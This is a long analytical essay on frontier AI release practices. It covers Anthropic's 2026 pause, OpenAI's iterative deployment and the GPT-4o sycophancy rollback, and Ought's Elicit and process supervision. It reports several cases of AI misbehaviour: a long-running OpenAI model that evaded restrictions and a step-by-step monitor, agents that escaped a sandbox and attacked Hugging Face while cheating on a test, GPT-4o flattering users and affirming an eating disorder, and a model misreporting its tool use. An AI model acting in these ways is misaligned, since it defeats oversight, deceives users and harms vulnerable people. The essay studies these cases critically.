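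Employees discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use or offering them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The companies would lose sales either way but could still use the models for research. An unreleased research version of Claude has helped a mathematician produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics.

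Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Anthropic is right, which weakens the case for treating internal use as a cautious compromise. Withholding a model stops criminals from renting it, but the company's own agents can still escape or damage its systems. Internal use would also give the company's researchers a powerful tool that outsiders could not examine.

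OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Exame reported that neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released the two GPT-6.2 models a week earlier.

### Anthropic's pause in November

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation from November to January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that some launches had already slipped.

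The pause evidently did not cover every new model. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public earlier that month, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* described the pause as applying to some frontier models. Anthropic seems to have decided to withhold particular models until their safeguards are ready. Releasing such a model to selected customers first would be consistent with that decision.

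A pause in releases quickly costs a company money. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pretraining delay has a less immediate cost, because it affects an unreleased generation and leaves current products on sale. Several outlets confused the two kinds of delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, for example, reported that the company had postponed the release of its next generation from November to January, when it had postponed the start of training.

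In the months before the announcement, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to security, alignment and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It had also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data.

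Delaying pretraining can set a company back less than delaying a finished model. If Anthropic would have had to stop for this security work later anyway, doing it first could push back the release by less than six weeks. The company also continued smaller research projects during the delay. Amodei still called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR estimate in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, losing six weeks of progress would set the company back about as much as losing twelve weeks a year earlier.

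Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During this time it will not use the model for research into making later models more capable, though safety work can start once the company has approved the model for internal use. Without such a wait, a company could hold a model back from customers but immediately use it to build a more powerful one.

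In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepted that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but thought that at other times it does not, and that outside pressure sometimes forces it to act. The 2026 cases support this mixed view. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a government order, but it chose the November delays itself, alongside proposals for a law that would also bind its rivals.

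### Why one day's share price proves little

The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is poor evidence that investors rewarded the company for slowing down.

Investors had probably known about the pretraining delay for six days, since Axios reported on 24 November that, according to a company spokesperson, Anthropic had delayed pretraining a model to strengthen security. Before the market opened that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price. The delay was therefore in the news on both a bad day and a good day for the shares.

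The share price was also moving a lot for other reasons. The company's value reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, then settled at about $1.3 trillion during a wider fall in AI shares. A 16% rise is less remarkable after a fall of about a third in under two weeks. Even on 30 November, the shares were up only 8% when the Financial Times reported on them, and the gain roughly doubled by the close, although Amodei's essay had not changed.

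Investors could also have liked the essay for reasons unrelated to safety. Some may have expected new laws to burden Anthropic's competitors, or taken the delay as a sign that its next model was unusually powerful. To separate these explanations, an economist would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over many announced delays, but Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days.

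## Learning from a released model and correcting it

Once a company releases a model, customers use it in ways its testers never tried. OpenAI therefore bases part of its safety strategy on iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early and often so that real use reveals problems while they are still small.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published shortly after GPT-4 came out, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Because it could not predict every way people would benefit from its models or abuse them, it released them to a gradually widening group and ran them on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and act on it.

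OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a broader reason. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which would make exaggerated caution with weak systems good practice for AGI. It says this is why it initially held back GPT-2. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and releases also give society time to adapt. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared this with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

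OpenAI does not set the argument out as a list, but it needs four premises:

- failures that tests miss show up when people use the model;
- the harm from early models is small and reversible;
- the company corrects a fault faster than the harm from it grows;
- what the company learns still applies to stronger models.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Tests before a launch seldom provide such evidence about rare failures, so a company that required it before holding a model back would nearly always release. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the post was strong given its assumptions but disagreed with several of them.

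### A harm that strikes one user in a million

Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users gets an update that seriously harms one user in a million each week. The company runs 5,000 tests before launch, and we generously assume that each is as revealing as a week of one person's use. The chance that at least one test reveals the harm is about 0.5%. By the 3/*n* bound, 5,000 tests that find no harm rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,700.

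If the company releases the update to 1% of its users, it reaches 12 million people and harms about 12 of them in a week. A full release would harm about 1,200. If the company notices the problem during the small release and stops there, it prevents almost all of that harm.

Real use can therefore reveal a failure that tests had almost no chance of finding, but only by harming some users. Unless the company asked for volunteers, those users may not know they were part of a trial.

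Better tests narrow this gap but don't close it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations through an unreleased model, which writes a new answer to the user's last message. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each user in the example sends 20 messages a week, the harm occurs once in 20 million messages, which is 100 times too rare for the method to measure.

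### Small releases and rollbacks

A company can release an update to a small random sample of users while everyone else stays on the old model. Comparing the two groups is called an A/B test. Both groups use the product over the same period, so a holiday or news event affects them equally. Staff watch complaints, ratings, usage and the output of automatic monitors. If something goes wrong, they return everyone to the old model, which is called a rollback.

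As with release conditions, it helps to set the threshold for a rollback in advance. Suppose the old model causes the same harm to one user in five million each week. A 1% sample would have about 2.4 cases a week with the old model and 12 with the new one. The company could decide to roll back if it sees at least seven cases in the first week. An update that was no worse than the old model would trigger this rule about 1% of the time, and the faulty update about 95% of the time.

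These figures assume that the company sees every case. If it detects only half of them, the same rule catches the faulty update 39% of the time. Lowering the threshold to four detected cases would raise this to about 85%, with false alarms about 3% of the time. The company therefore needs to estimate how many cases its monitors miss before it chooses a threshold. It also needs to know which harm to count, which OpenAI did not know in April 2025.

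### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each combining many small changes to its training. OpenAI meant the April update to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

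Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them whether or not they are right. The updated GPT-4o also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and ChatGPT supplied them.

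Before launch, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally showed good results. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems.

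The only warning came from OpenAI's "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics and launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users had the complete update for about four days. ChatGPT had 500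 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them the update harmed.

The earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account of 2 May, which reminded him of a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a system fails. In that account, OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

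- it would treat deception, unreliability and problems of personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good;
- it would test for sycophancy before launches;
- it would give more weight to its expert testers;
- it would sometimes offer an early version to volunteers;
- it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The quick rollback is good evidence for iterative deployment, but the earlier A/B test is evidence against relying on small releases. OpenAI measured whether users liked the new model, and flattery is a fault that many users like. A longer trial with more people would probably have produced the same favourable result more precisely. To catch the problem, OpenAI would have needed a different measurement, such as how often the model endorsed a user's bad idea.

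### Failures that stay hidden

The best support for the premise that failures show up in use comes from a trial with OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives more detail about the unreleased model that had posted benchmark results on GitHub. The model could work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. OpenAI's tests had not captured this behavior. Sometimes each step looked acceptable but the sequence defeated a security control, so a monitor that judged single actions could miss the problem.

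Before letting staff use the model again, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out, so OpenAI's judgement seems too lenient.

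This trial suited the approach because the users were employees who had no reason to hide anything. Someone planning an attack does have a reason, and can spread questions across several accounts and make each question look like homework. If that works, the company's monitoring data will look the same as if nobody had misused the model, so a low count of detected misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

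OpenAI's studies of real use also leave out many conversations. For its research on simulated deployment, it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API requests, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed it to use their data. Some of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but a person with something to hide can use one of these options to stay out of the research.

A company can have evidence of danger and still fail to act on it. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reported that Altman apologised in 2026 for not alerting the police to alarming chat logs connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that families of the victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, and that the company said it had strengthened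 its safeguards.

### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

The premise that early harm is small and reversible usually holds for software faults such as a bad summary or a rude answer, which the next version can fix. But ChatGPT also talks to people in crisis, for whom harm can be serious and permanent. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, took his own life in July 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT responded to his suicidal thoughts with approval for several hours. The Decoder's *Facing lawsuits, OpenAI rewires ChatGPT for safer teen use* reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and had updated the model in October to recognise such situations and calm them.

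OpenAI has disputed families' claims that its product contributed to such harm. If the allegations are true, the October update may have protected later users, but it came about three months after Shamblin's death. Defenders of iterative deployment can argue that these cases cause less total harm than a much stronger model might if the company had learned nothing from earlier ones. Even if they are right, that does not help the people harmed. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said of cases involving young people that "any one of these instances is too many".

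Information is also hard to take back once it is public. OpenAI quickly closed a GitHub post by its long-running model, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method, and it was credited in at least six later records. The method was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but a dangerous discovery could spread the same way.

A company cannot roll back a model once it has published the weights. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can replace it for every user within about a day. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the refusals with further training, and run the model where the developer can't see it. The developer could release a corrected version, but the people it most wants to stop would keep the old one. It also can't start by releasing the weights to 1% of users, because any of them could pass the file on. The developer therefore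 has to rely entirely on tests before release, whereas with a hosted model it can also use monitoring and rollbacks. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that a decision to publish weights should take into account how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

### How quickly corrections arrive

In the example above, about 170 people would suffer the harm each day after a full release. If the company took four days to remove the update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the total would be nearly 700 people. If it took three months, the total would be about 15,000.

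OpenAI corrected GPT-4o quickly, in part because users could easily see the fault and an older version was ready to use. Protecting teenagers has taken much longer because OpenAI had to build new systems. In 2025 it added parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which estimates users' ages, suggests breaks, and lets families set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

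Two months later the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that the alerts often came late or not at all when its test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts could take hours to become active after a parent linked an account, so much of the testing might have ended too early. Common Sense Media said it had linked some accounts for long enough and that none of them had produced a timely alert, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Notifications arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The study used little more than a dozen accounts, too few to give a reliable failure rate. But an alert that takes weeks to arrive is of little use in an emergency, and OpenAI had introduced the alerts in response to earlier failures.

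OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October, which CNA reported in *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might pause an account after several such conversations. ChatGPT would also give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even when a question looked harmless.

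Corrections also take engineers away from product work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A company that releases often needs to keep some engineers free for corrections, or new faults will delay repairs to earlier ones.

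### Do the lessons apply to stronger models?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether experience with one model helps with the next. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI replayed conversations from an older model through its successor, counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

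Where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases. The team could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests only on disallowed content, such as sexual material. The method was right in 92% of those cases, while the usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 54%. Ordinary conversations with an old model can therefore help a company predict how a new one will behave.

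The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. One reason is that many rates had barely changed, which suggests that closely related models have similar faults.

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. An underestimate of that size for a more dangerous behaviour could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

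All these models belonged to one series and came out within about seven months, so they are weak evidence about a model that can do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The method also depends partly on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning, and Brockman expects this kind of monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out.

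Lessons learned in one part of a company may not reach the others. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026, the same day it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack there. The new monitoring covered staff's use of the long-running model, but the attack came from a research test that apparently had no equivalent protection. In both cases, persistent agents looked for a way out of a sandbox.

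### Incident reports and evidence before release

Incident reports can spread such lessons further. Under a process OpenAI introduced in September 2026, any employee can flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer, so the most serious incidents may have no fixed deadline.

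An incident can qualify for an OpenAI report even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This lets other developers test their own models for a fault before it hurts anyone. But OpenAI cautioned that its first six reports did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether its models are improving. To make that possible, OpenAI would have to publish rates, along with the number of conversations or tasks it had checked. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and to update it every six months.

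OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but it now wants more of the evidence beforehand. Its September guidelines call for a safety case before a frontier training run continues. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Altman also said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

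This is a substantial change in emphasis, though OpenAI had left room for it. Its earlier statement said that some future models might be too risky to release widely, and that it might instead test them in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. Under each of these restrictions, the company would learn less from public use and depend more on the tests and monitoring it had in place beforehand.

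## Building reasoning tools quickly: Ought and Elicit

A company that trains no frontier models can also try to learn about safety by releasing products. Ought, a small American non-profit laboratory, wanted to test whether a safer way of building AI would work on real problems. It used that approach to build Elicit, a research assistant for scientific papers.

### Supervising the steps as well as the answer

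Ought stated in *The Plan for Elicit* (2022) that its mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". It wanted AI to be more helpful for long-term forecasting, planning and research than for persuasion or for keeping people engaged. Developers find it easier to train AI for persuasion and engagement because the results arrive quickly, while a thirty-year forecast can't be checked in time to reward the model.

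Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of building a system. With outcome supervision, engineers adjust the whole system to improve its final score, without controlling how its parts develop. With process supervision, they divide the task into steps that a person can understand, and train or check each step separately. For example, someone wondering whether to take iron supplements could clarify the question, search for papers, discard studies with weak methods or very different participants, and summarise the rest. A person who can't judge the final advice can still check whether a paper describes a randomised trial.

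Ought also thought process supervision was safer, because a capable system trained on outcomes would eventually find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four years later were trying to cheat on a test, which is the kind of failure Ought had in mind. Nobody knows whether process supervision would have prevented it.

Ought conceded that past experience counted against its approach, since in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had overtaken those that engineers assembled from meaningful parts. A commenter on Ought's argument suggested that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the desired outcome. Each step in Elicit still ran on a conventionally trained language model, so Ought could inspect what passed between the steps but not what happened inside one.

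### Why Ought built a product

Ought first tested its idea by dividing problems among human participants. Its staff found choosing a suitable task about as hard as choosing a method, and when an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the task or the method was at fault. A product would give them tasks that people wanted done. *AI safety needs great product builders*, an essay from Ought's team, also called interface design an alignment problem. This is plausible for process supervision, since users can check only the steps a product shows them.

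Ought started with researchers because they care how someone reached a conclusion, and with literature reviews because these already follow explicit procedures. By April 2022, Elicit combined about ten subtasks, including ranking papers, using each abstract to answer the user's question in one sentence, and looking for criticism of a study's methods. About 1,500 people used it each month. By August, around 10,000 did, according to a question-and-answer session with Ought.

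Elicit soon ran into a problem with its underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was given the whole abstract and could have copied the right sentence, but it sometimes made up a claim instead. Ought trained it further on examples, which made its answers more relevant but at first increased the number of made-up claims. Better examples then reduced them. In the discussion of *The Plan for Elicit* on the Alignment Forum, Ought's team put the remaining rate of misrepresentation at about 10%, which it called "obviously still unacceptable". At that rate, if errors are independent, a table of 20 summaries has only a 12% chance of containing none. Ought kept Elicit available while it worked on the problem.

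### The 2023 experiment

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) describes how Ought improved such a system. A developer splits a task into a few steps, runs them on papers with known answers, finds the step that failed, improves it and repeats. To make failures easier to find, the team built ICE, an open-source tool that displays every step's inputs and outputs.

The starting point was Elicit's method at the time. One model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. The team measured accuracy on papers it had set aside for testing:

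| Task | Test items | Starting method | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to their treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The fourth result is the most encouraging, because the team developed the method on medical trials and it also worked best in an unrelated field. The other results need some caution. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, but only 10% on the second. With 20 test items, a score of 65% could reflect a true accuracy between about 41% and 85%. In the third task, the papers gave no information for 79 of the 135 items, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, more than the starting method.

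The experiment also only partly supports the idea of copying human reasoning. For the first task, the team had the program list the groups in a trial and ask whether any of them received a placebo, as a careful reader would. Almost all the improvement came from a cruder step that asked the question of every paragraph and combined the answers. In the third task, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy to 61%, but adding a step to discard surplus paragraphs, or one to supply missing context, lowered it to 54%. Showing the model examples of good answers raised it to 70%. Inspecting the steps clearly helped the developers find faults, but adding more steps did not reliably improve the answers.

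Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers while they supervised the program. Process supervision matters most for alignment when the supervisor doesn't know the answer, a case the experiment did not cover.

### From non-profit to company

In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a legal form Anthropic also uses. Most of the staff moved with it. Ought (2023) said that three directors with no conflict of interest had made the decision, with help from an independent valuation. One of these directors was Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped Ought's approach. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years, but said it might resume activities if Elicit made profits.

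The new company raised $9 million, and Elicit reported that more than 200,000 researchers used the product each month, about 20 times as many as in August 2022. The sale therefore funded continued work on the product but left the non-profit with little capacity for research.

### Testing a product on another company's model

A company like Elicit has to measure for itself whether its product extracts the right dose from a drug trial, because a supplier's system card won't cover that, even if it covers whether the model can help build a weapon. The company also has to test the whole chain of steps together. If a task needs ten steps and each succeeds independently 98% of the time, all ten succeed only 82% of the time.

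In 2022 Ought relied on contractors' evaluations, its own use of Elicit, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users. Users' ratings are easy to collect but miss plausible errors, because someone who asks Elicit how many people took part in a study usually doesn't already know the number.

Citations need a separate check, because a statement can be true even if the paper cited for it doesn't support it. Ought planned to use a second model to compare each summary with its abstract. A company can run such a check on every answer, but it first needs to compare the results with human judgement, as with any automatic grader.

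Missed studies are harder to notice because they leave no visible error on the screen. In 2022, one user told Ought that Elicit had failed to find several papers they expected. To measure such omissions systematically, a company needs a nearly complete list of the relevant studies from another source, such as a finished systematic review. Specialists produce these reviews by searching many databases and screening the results against fixed criteria.

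Finally, the company has to look for regressions, tasks that stop working when the supplier changes the model. Suppose it keeps 400 questions with known answers. The old model gets 360 right and the new one 348. Considered separately, scores of 90% and 87% could easily differ by chance. But comparing the answers question by question may show that the new model fixed 6 errors and introduced 18. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The company can then read the 18 new errors and decide whether to adjust its instructions, stay on the old model for now or try another supplier.

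An essay on Elicit published by the OECD noted that several suppliers of language models had appeared in the year before early 2022, and that such models might become commodities. That would give a small company more bargaining power, but the company would still have to repeat its tests for each model it considered.

### How many studies Elicit missed

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested the paid version, Elicit Pro, against four completed reviews. In February and March 2025, they turned each review's question into an Elicit query. Elicit retrieved the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and screened them against criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. The eligible studies in the table are all the suitable ones that either method found.

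| Review | Eligible studies | Original review found | Elicit included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 56 | 16 |
| Value for money of physical activity programmes | 51 | 50 | 13 |
| Vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Methods of breast reconstruction | 45 | 41 | 16 |

Elicit's average sensitivity, the share of eligible studies it included, was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. Lau and Golder consider at least 90% necessary for a systematic review. Both sensitivity figures may be too high, because the total of eligible studies leaves out any that both Elicit and the original reviewers missed. Elicit did find 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had overlooked.

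Elicit missed 125 studies that the original reviews included. Its search did not retrieve 91 of them, although 76 of those were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches. It retrieved the other 34 but rejected them.

Elicit's precision, the share of selected papers that were eligible, averaged 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original reviews. This comparison favors Elicit because its figure was measured after automatic screening, while the reviews' figure was measured before people had screened anything. Before screening, about 115 of the 2,000 papers Elicit retrieved were eligible, or just under 6%. Elicit's advantage is that it does a first round of screening for the user, though it loses some eligible studies in the process.

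The glaucoma study *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, also from 2025, found a similar weakness. Elicit located 15 of 30, 2 of 32, 6 of 14 and 3 of 30 of the studies in four earlier reviews, about a quarter overall. Eight reviews on health topics are a small sample, and Elicit may have improved since. Outsiders also can't easily tell which version they are judging. Lau and Golder named GPT-3 as the underlying model, relying on a 2023 product review that was probably out of date when they tested Elicit.

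A quick list in which two papers in five are relevant is useful to a user with a casual question, or to a researcher estimating how much literature exists before applying for a grant. A team writing a medical guideline can't rely on such a list, because the missing studies might change the conclusion. The team could run Elicit after a conventional search to look for studies that the databases missed. It would also need to check the papers Elicit rejected, and it could not reproduce the search, because Elicit does not disclose its full query.

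### What the product did for alignment

Supporters of Ought's approach can point to several things Ought learned from having users. Elicit supplied the tasks for the 2023 experiment, and ordinary questions about abstracts showed that a model could invent an answer even when the right one was available to it. The independent test adds some evidence that visible steps help people find errors. Elicit shows its judgement on each screening criterion, so Lau and Golder could see that it had accepted nine papers published before 2015 despite an instruction to exclude them. They also found that it had scored two copies of the same paper differently and accepted only one. They could say much less about the 91 studies missed in the search, because Elicit shows little of how it chooses papers at that stage.

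Critics doubted early on that Elicit had much to do with alignment. Ought's staff recognised that the feature that helped users most might teach them nothing about alignment, and that the best way to improve a product might simply be to use a larger model. They expected a for-profit company to find it harder to balance product work against alignment research. In 2022 Ought reassured a reader that, as a non-profit, it had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product", but Elicit has had investors since 2023.

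The stated goals narrowed too. Elicit described its mission as scaling up good reasoning with machine learning, starting with researchers. Neither this nor Ought's one-line mission mentioned alignment, but one of the two measures of success in Ought's plan was improving people's understanding of how to build advanced AI safely. The difference suggests that priorities changed, but it does not prove that customers caused the change. A record of alignment experiments that Elicit dropped to build features would be stronger evidence. Ought's directors also believed that the sale was the best way to pursue the mission, because a company could raise money to expand the work.

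There is much stronger evidence that Elicit's users helped Ought build a better research tool than that they helped make advanced AI safer. Ought's central safety claim was that checking a model's steps would protect people from a system that had learned to game their judgement. Researchers could test this by giving a model a reason to mislead supervisors who don't have the correct answers, then comparing how often the supervisors catch it when they check its steps and when they check only its conclusions. Ought had hoped to study a related question, how to help novices reach the judgements of experts. Elicit's customers would benefit from progress on that question, but they have little reason to pay for an experiment with a deliberately deceptive model.

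## Whether fast product work serves long-term safety research

Long-term safety research is meant to remain valid for models much stronger than today's, including ones whose mistakes people can't easily spot. Frontier developers, unlike Elicit, earn enough to pay for safety experiments that their customers don't need. Some leaders of these companies argue that building and selling AI is a good way to make later AI safer.

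Selling models doesn't guarantee that a company will do long-term safety research, and the research doesn't require releasing a model every month or two. Some arguments for having products therefore only weakly support releasing them quickly.

### What products give researchers

Sales pay for salaries and computing power on a scale that grants rarely match. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund exceeds £27 million, and a typical project gets between £50,000 and £1 million. At its reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in $7.5 million in under two hours.

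Product income helps safety research only if managers spend it there. Managers can argue that customers leave a company whose models fall behind, so it needs regular releases to keep paying its researchers. This is a good reason to stay roughly level with rivals, but a weaker reason to launch a few weeks earlier, because existing products keep earning money during a short delay.

Developers can also give their researchers the strongest models, including unreleased checkpoints, and let them change the training. OpenAI argues that independent researchers often find such work difficult. But a company could provide this access by training models without selling them, as Safe Superintelligence intends to do if its investors are patient enough. OpenAI also concedes that in many kinds of useful research, AI companies "do not retain a comparative advantage". It wants outsiders to pursue theoretical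 ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

Customers discover failures that tests miss, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But they can only find failures in existing models, and a much stronger model might hide its faults from them.

The most ambitious argument is that a successful company can spread safety methods through the whole industry. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes a method or adopts a responsible practice, and competitors copy it because they want the same recruits and customers. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

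thezvi liked this but suspected that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. He also thought that Anthropic's "top" was still far too low, so racing towards both higher safety standards and superintelligence was a poor bargain. Amodei's story is his own account of private conversations. If it is accurate, it is better evidence about practices that recruits can see, such as outside evaluation, than about slow research that few of them have heard of.

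### What launches take away

Each strong release gives rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A single launch plausibly speeds up the field by only a few weeks, since another company would soon release something similar, but many launches can add up to a large acceleration. Amodei also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for leading.

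Launches also use up researchers' time. Suppose each one takes a safety team away from its long-term work for two weeks. With a launch every seven weeks, the team loses 29% of its time, and with one every six months it loses about 8%. A company could avoid much of this loss by hiring separate staff for launches, but experts in dangerous biology or alignment are scarce. Some launch work also helps research, since a team that never works on a real product may solve the wrong problem.

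Research can also drift towards short-term problems. A fault that blocks next month's launch has a deadline and an executive waiting for the answer, while a method for controlling superhuman AI usually has neither. The best reply is that research on current models gets quick feedback, while a theory about future models can be wrong for years before anyone finds out. In 2024, Altman and Brockman responded to the collapse of OpenAI's best-known team for long-term safety research. They defended a greater emphasis on testing models under development, saying that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

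### The Superalignment pledge

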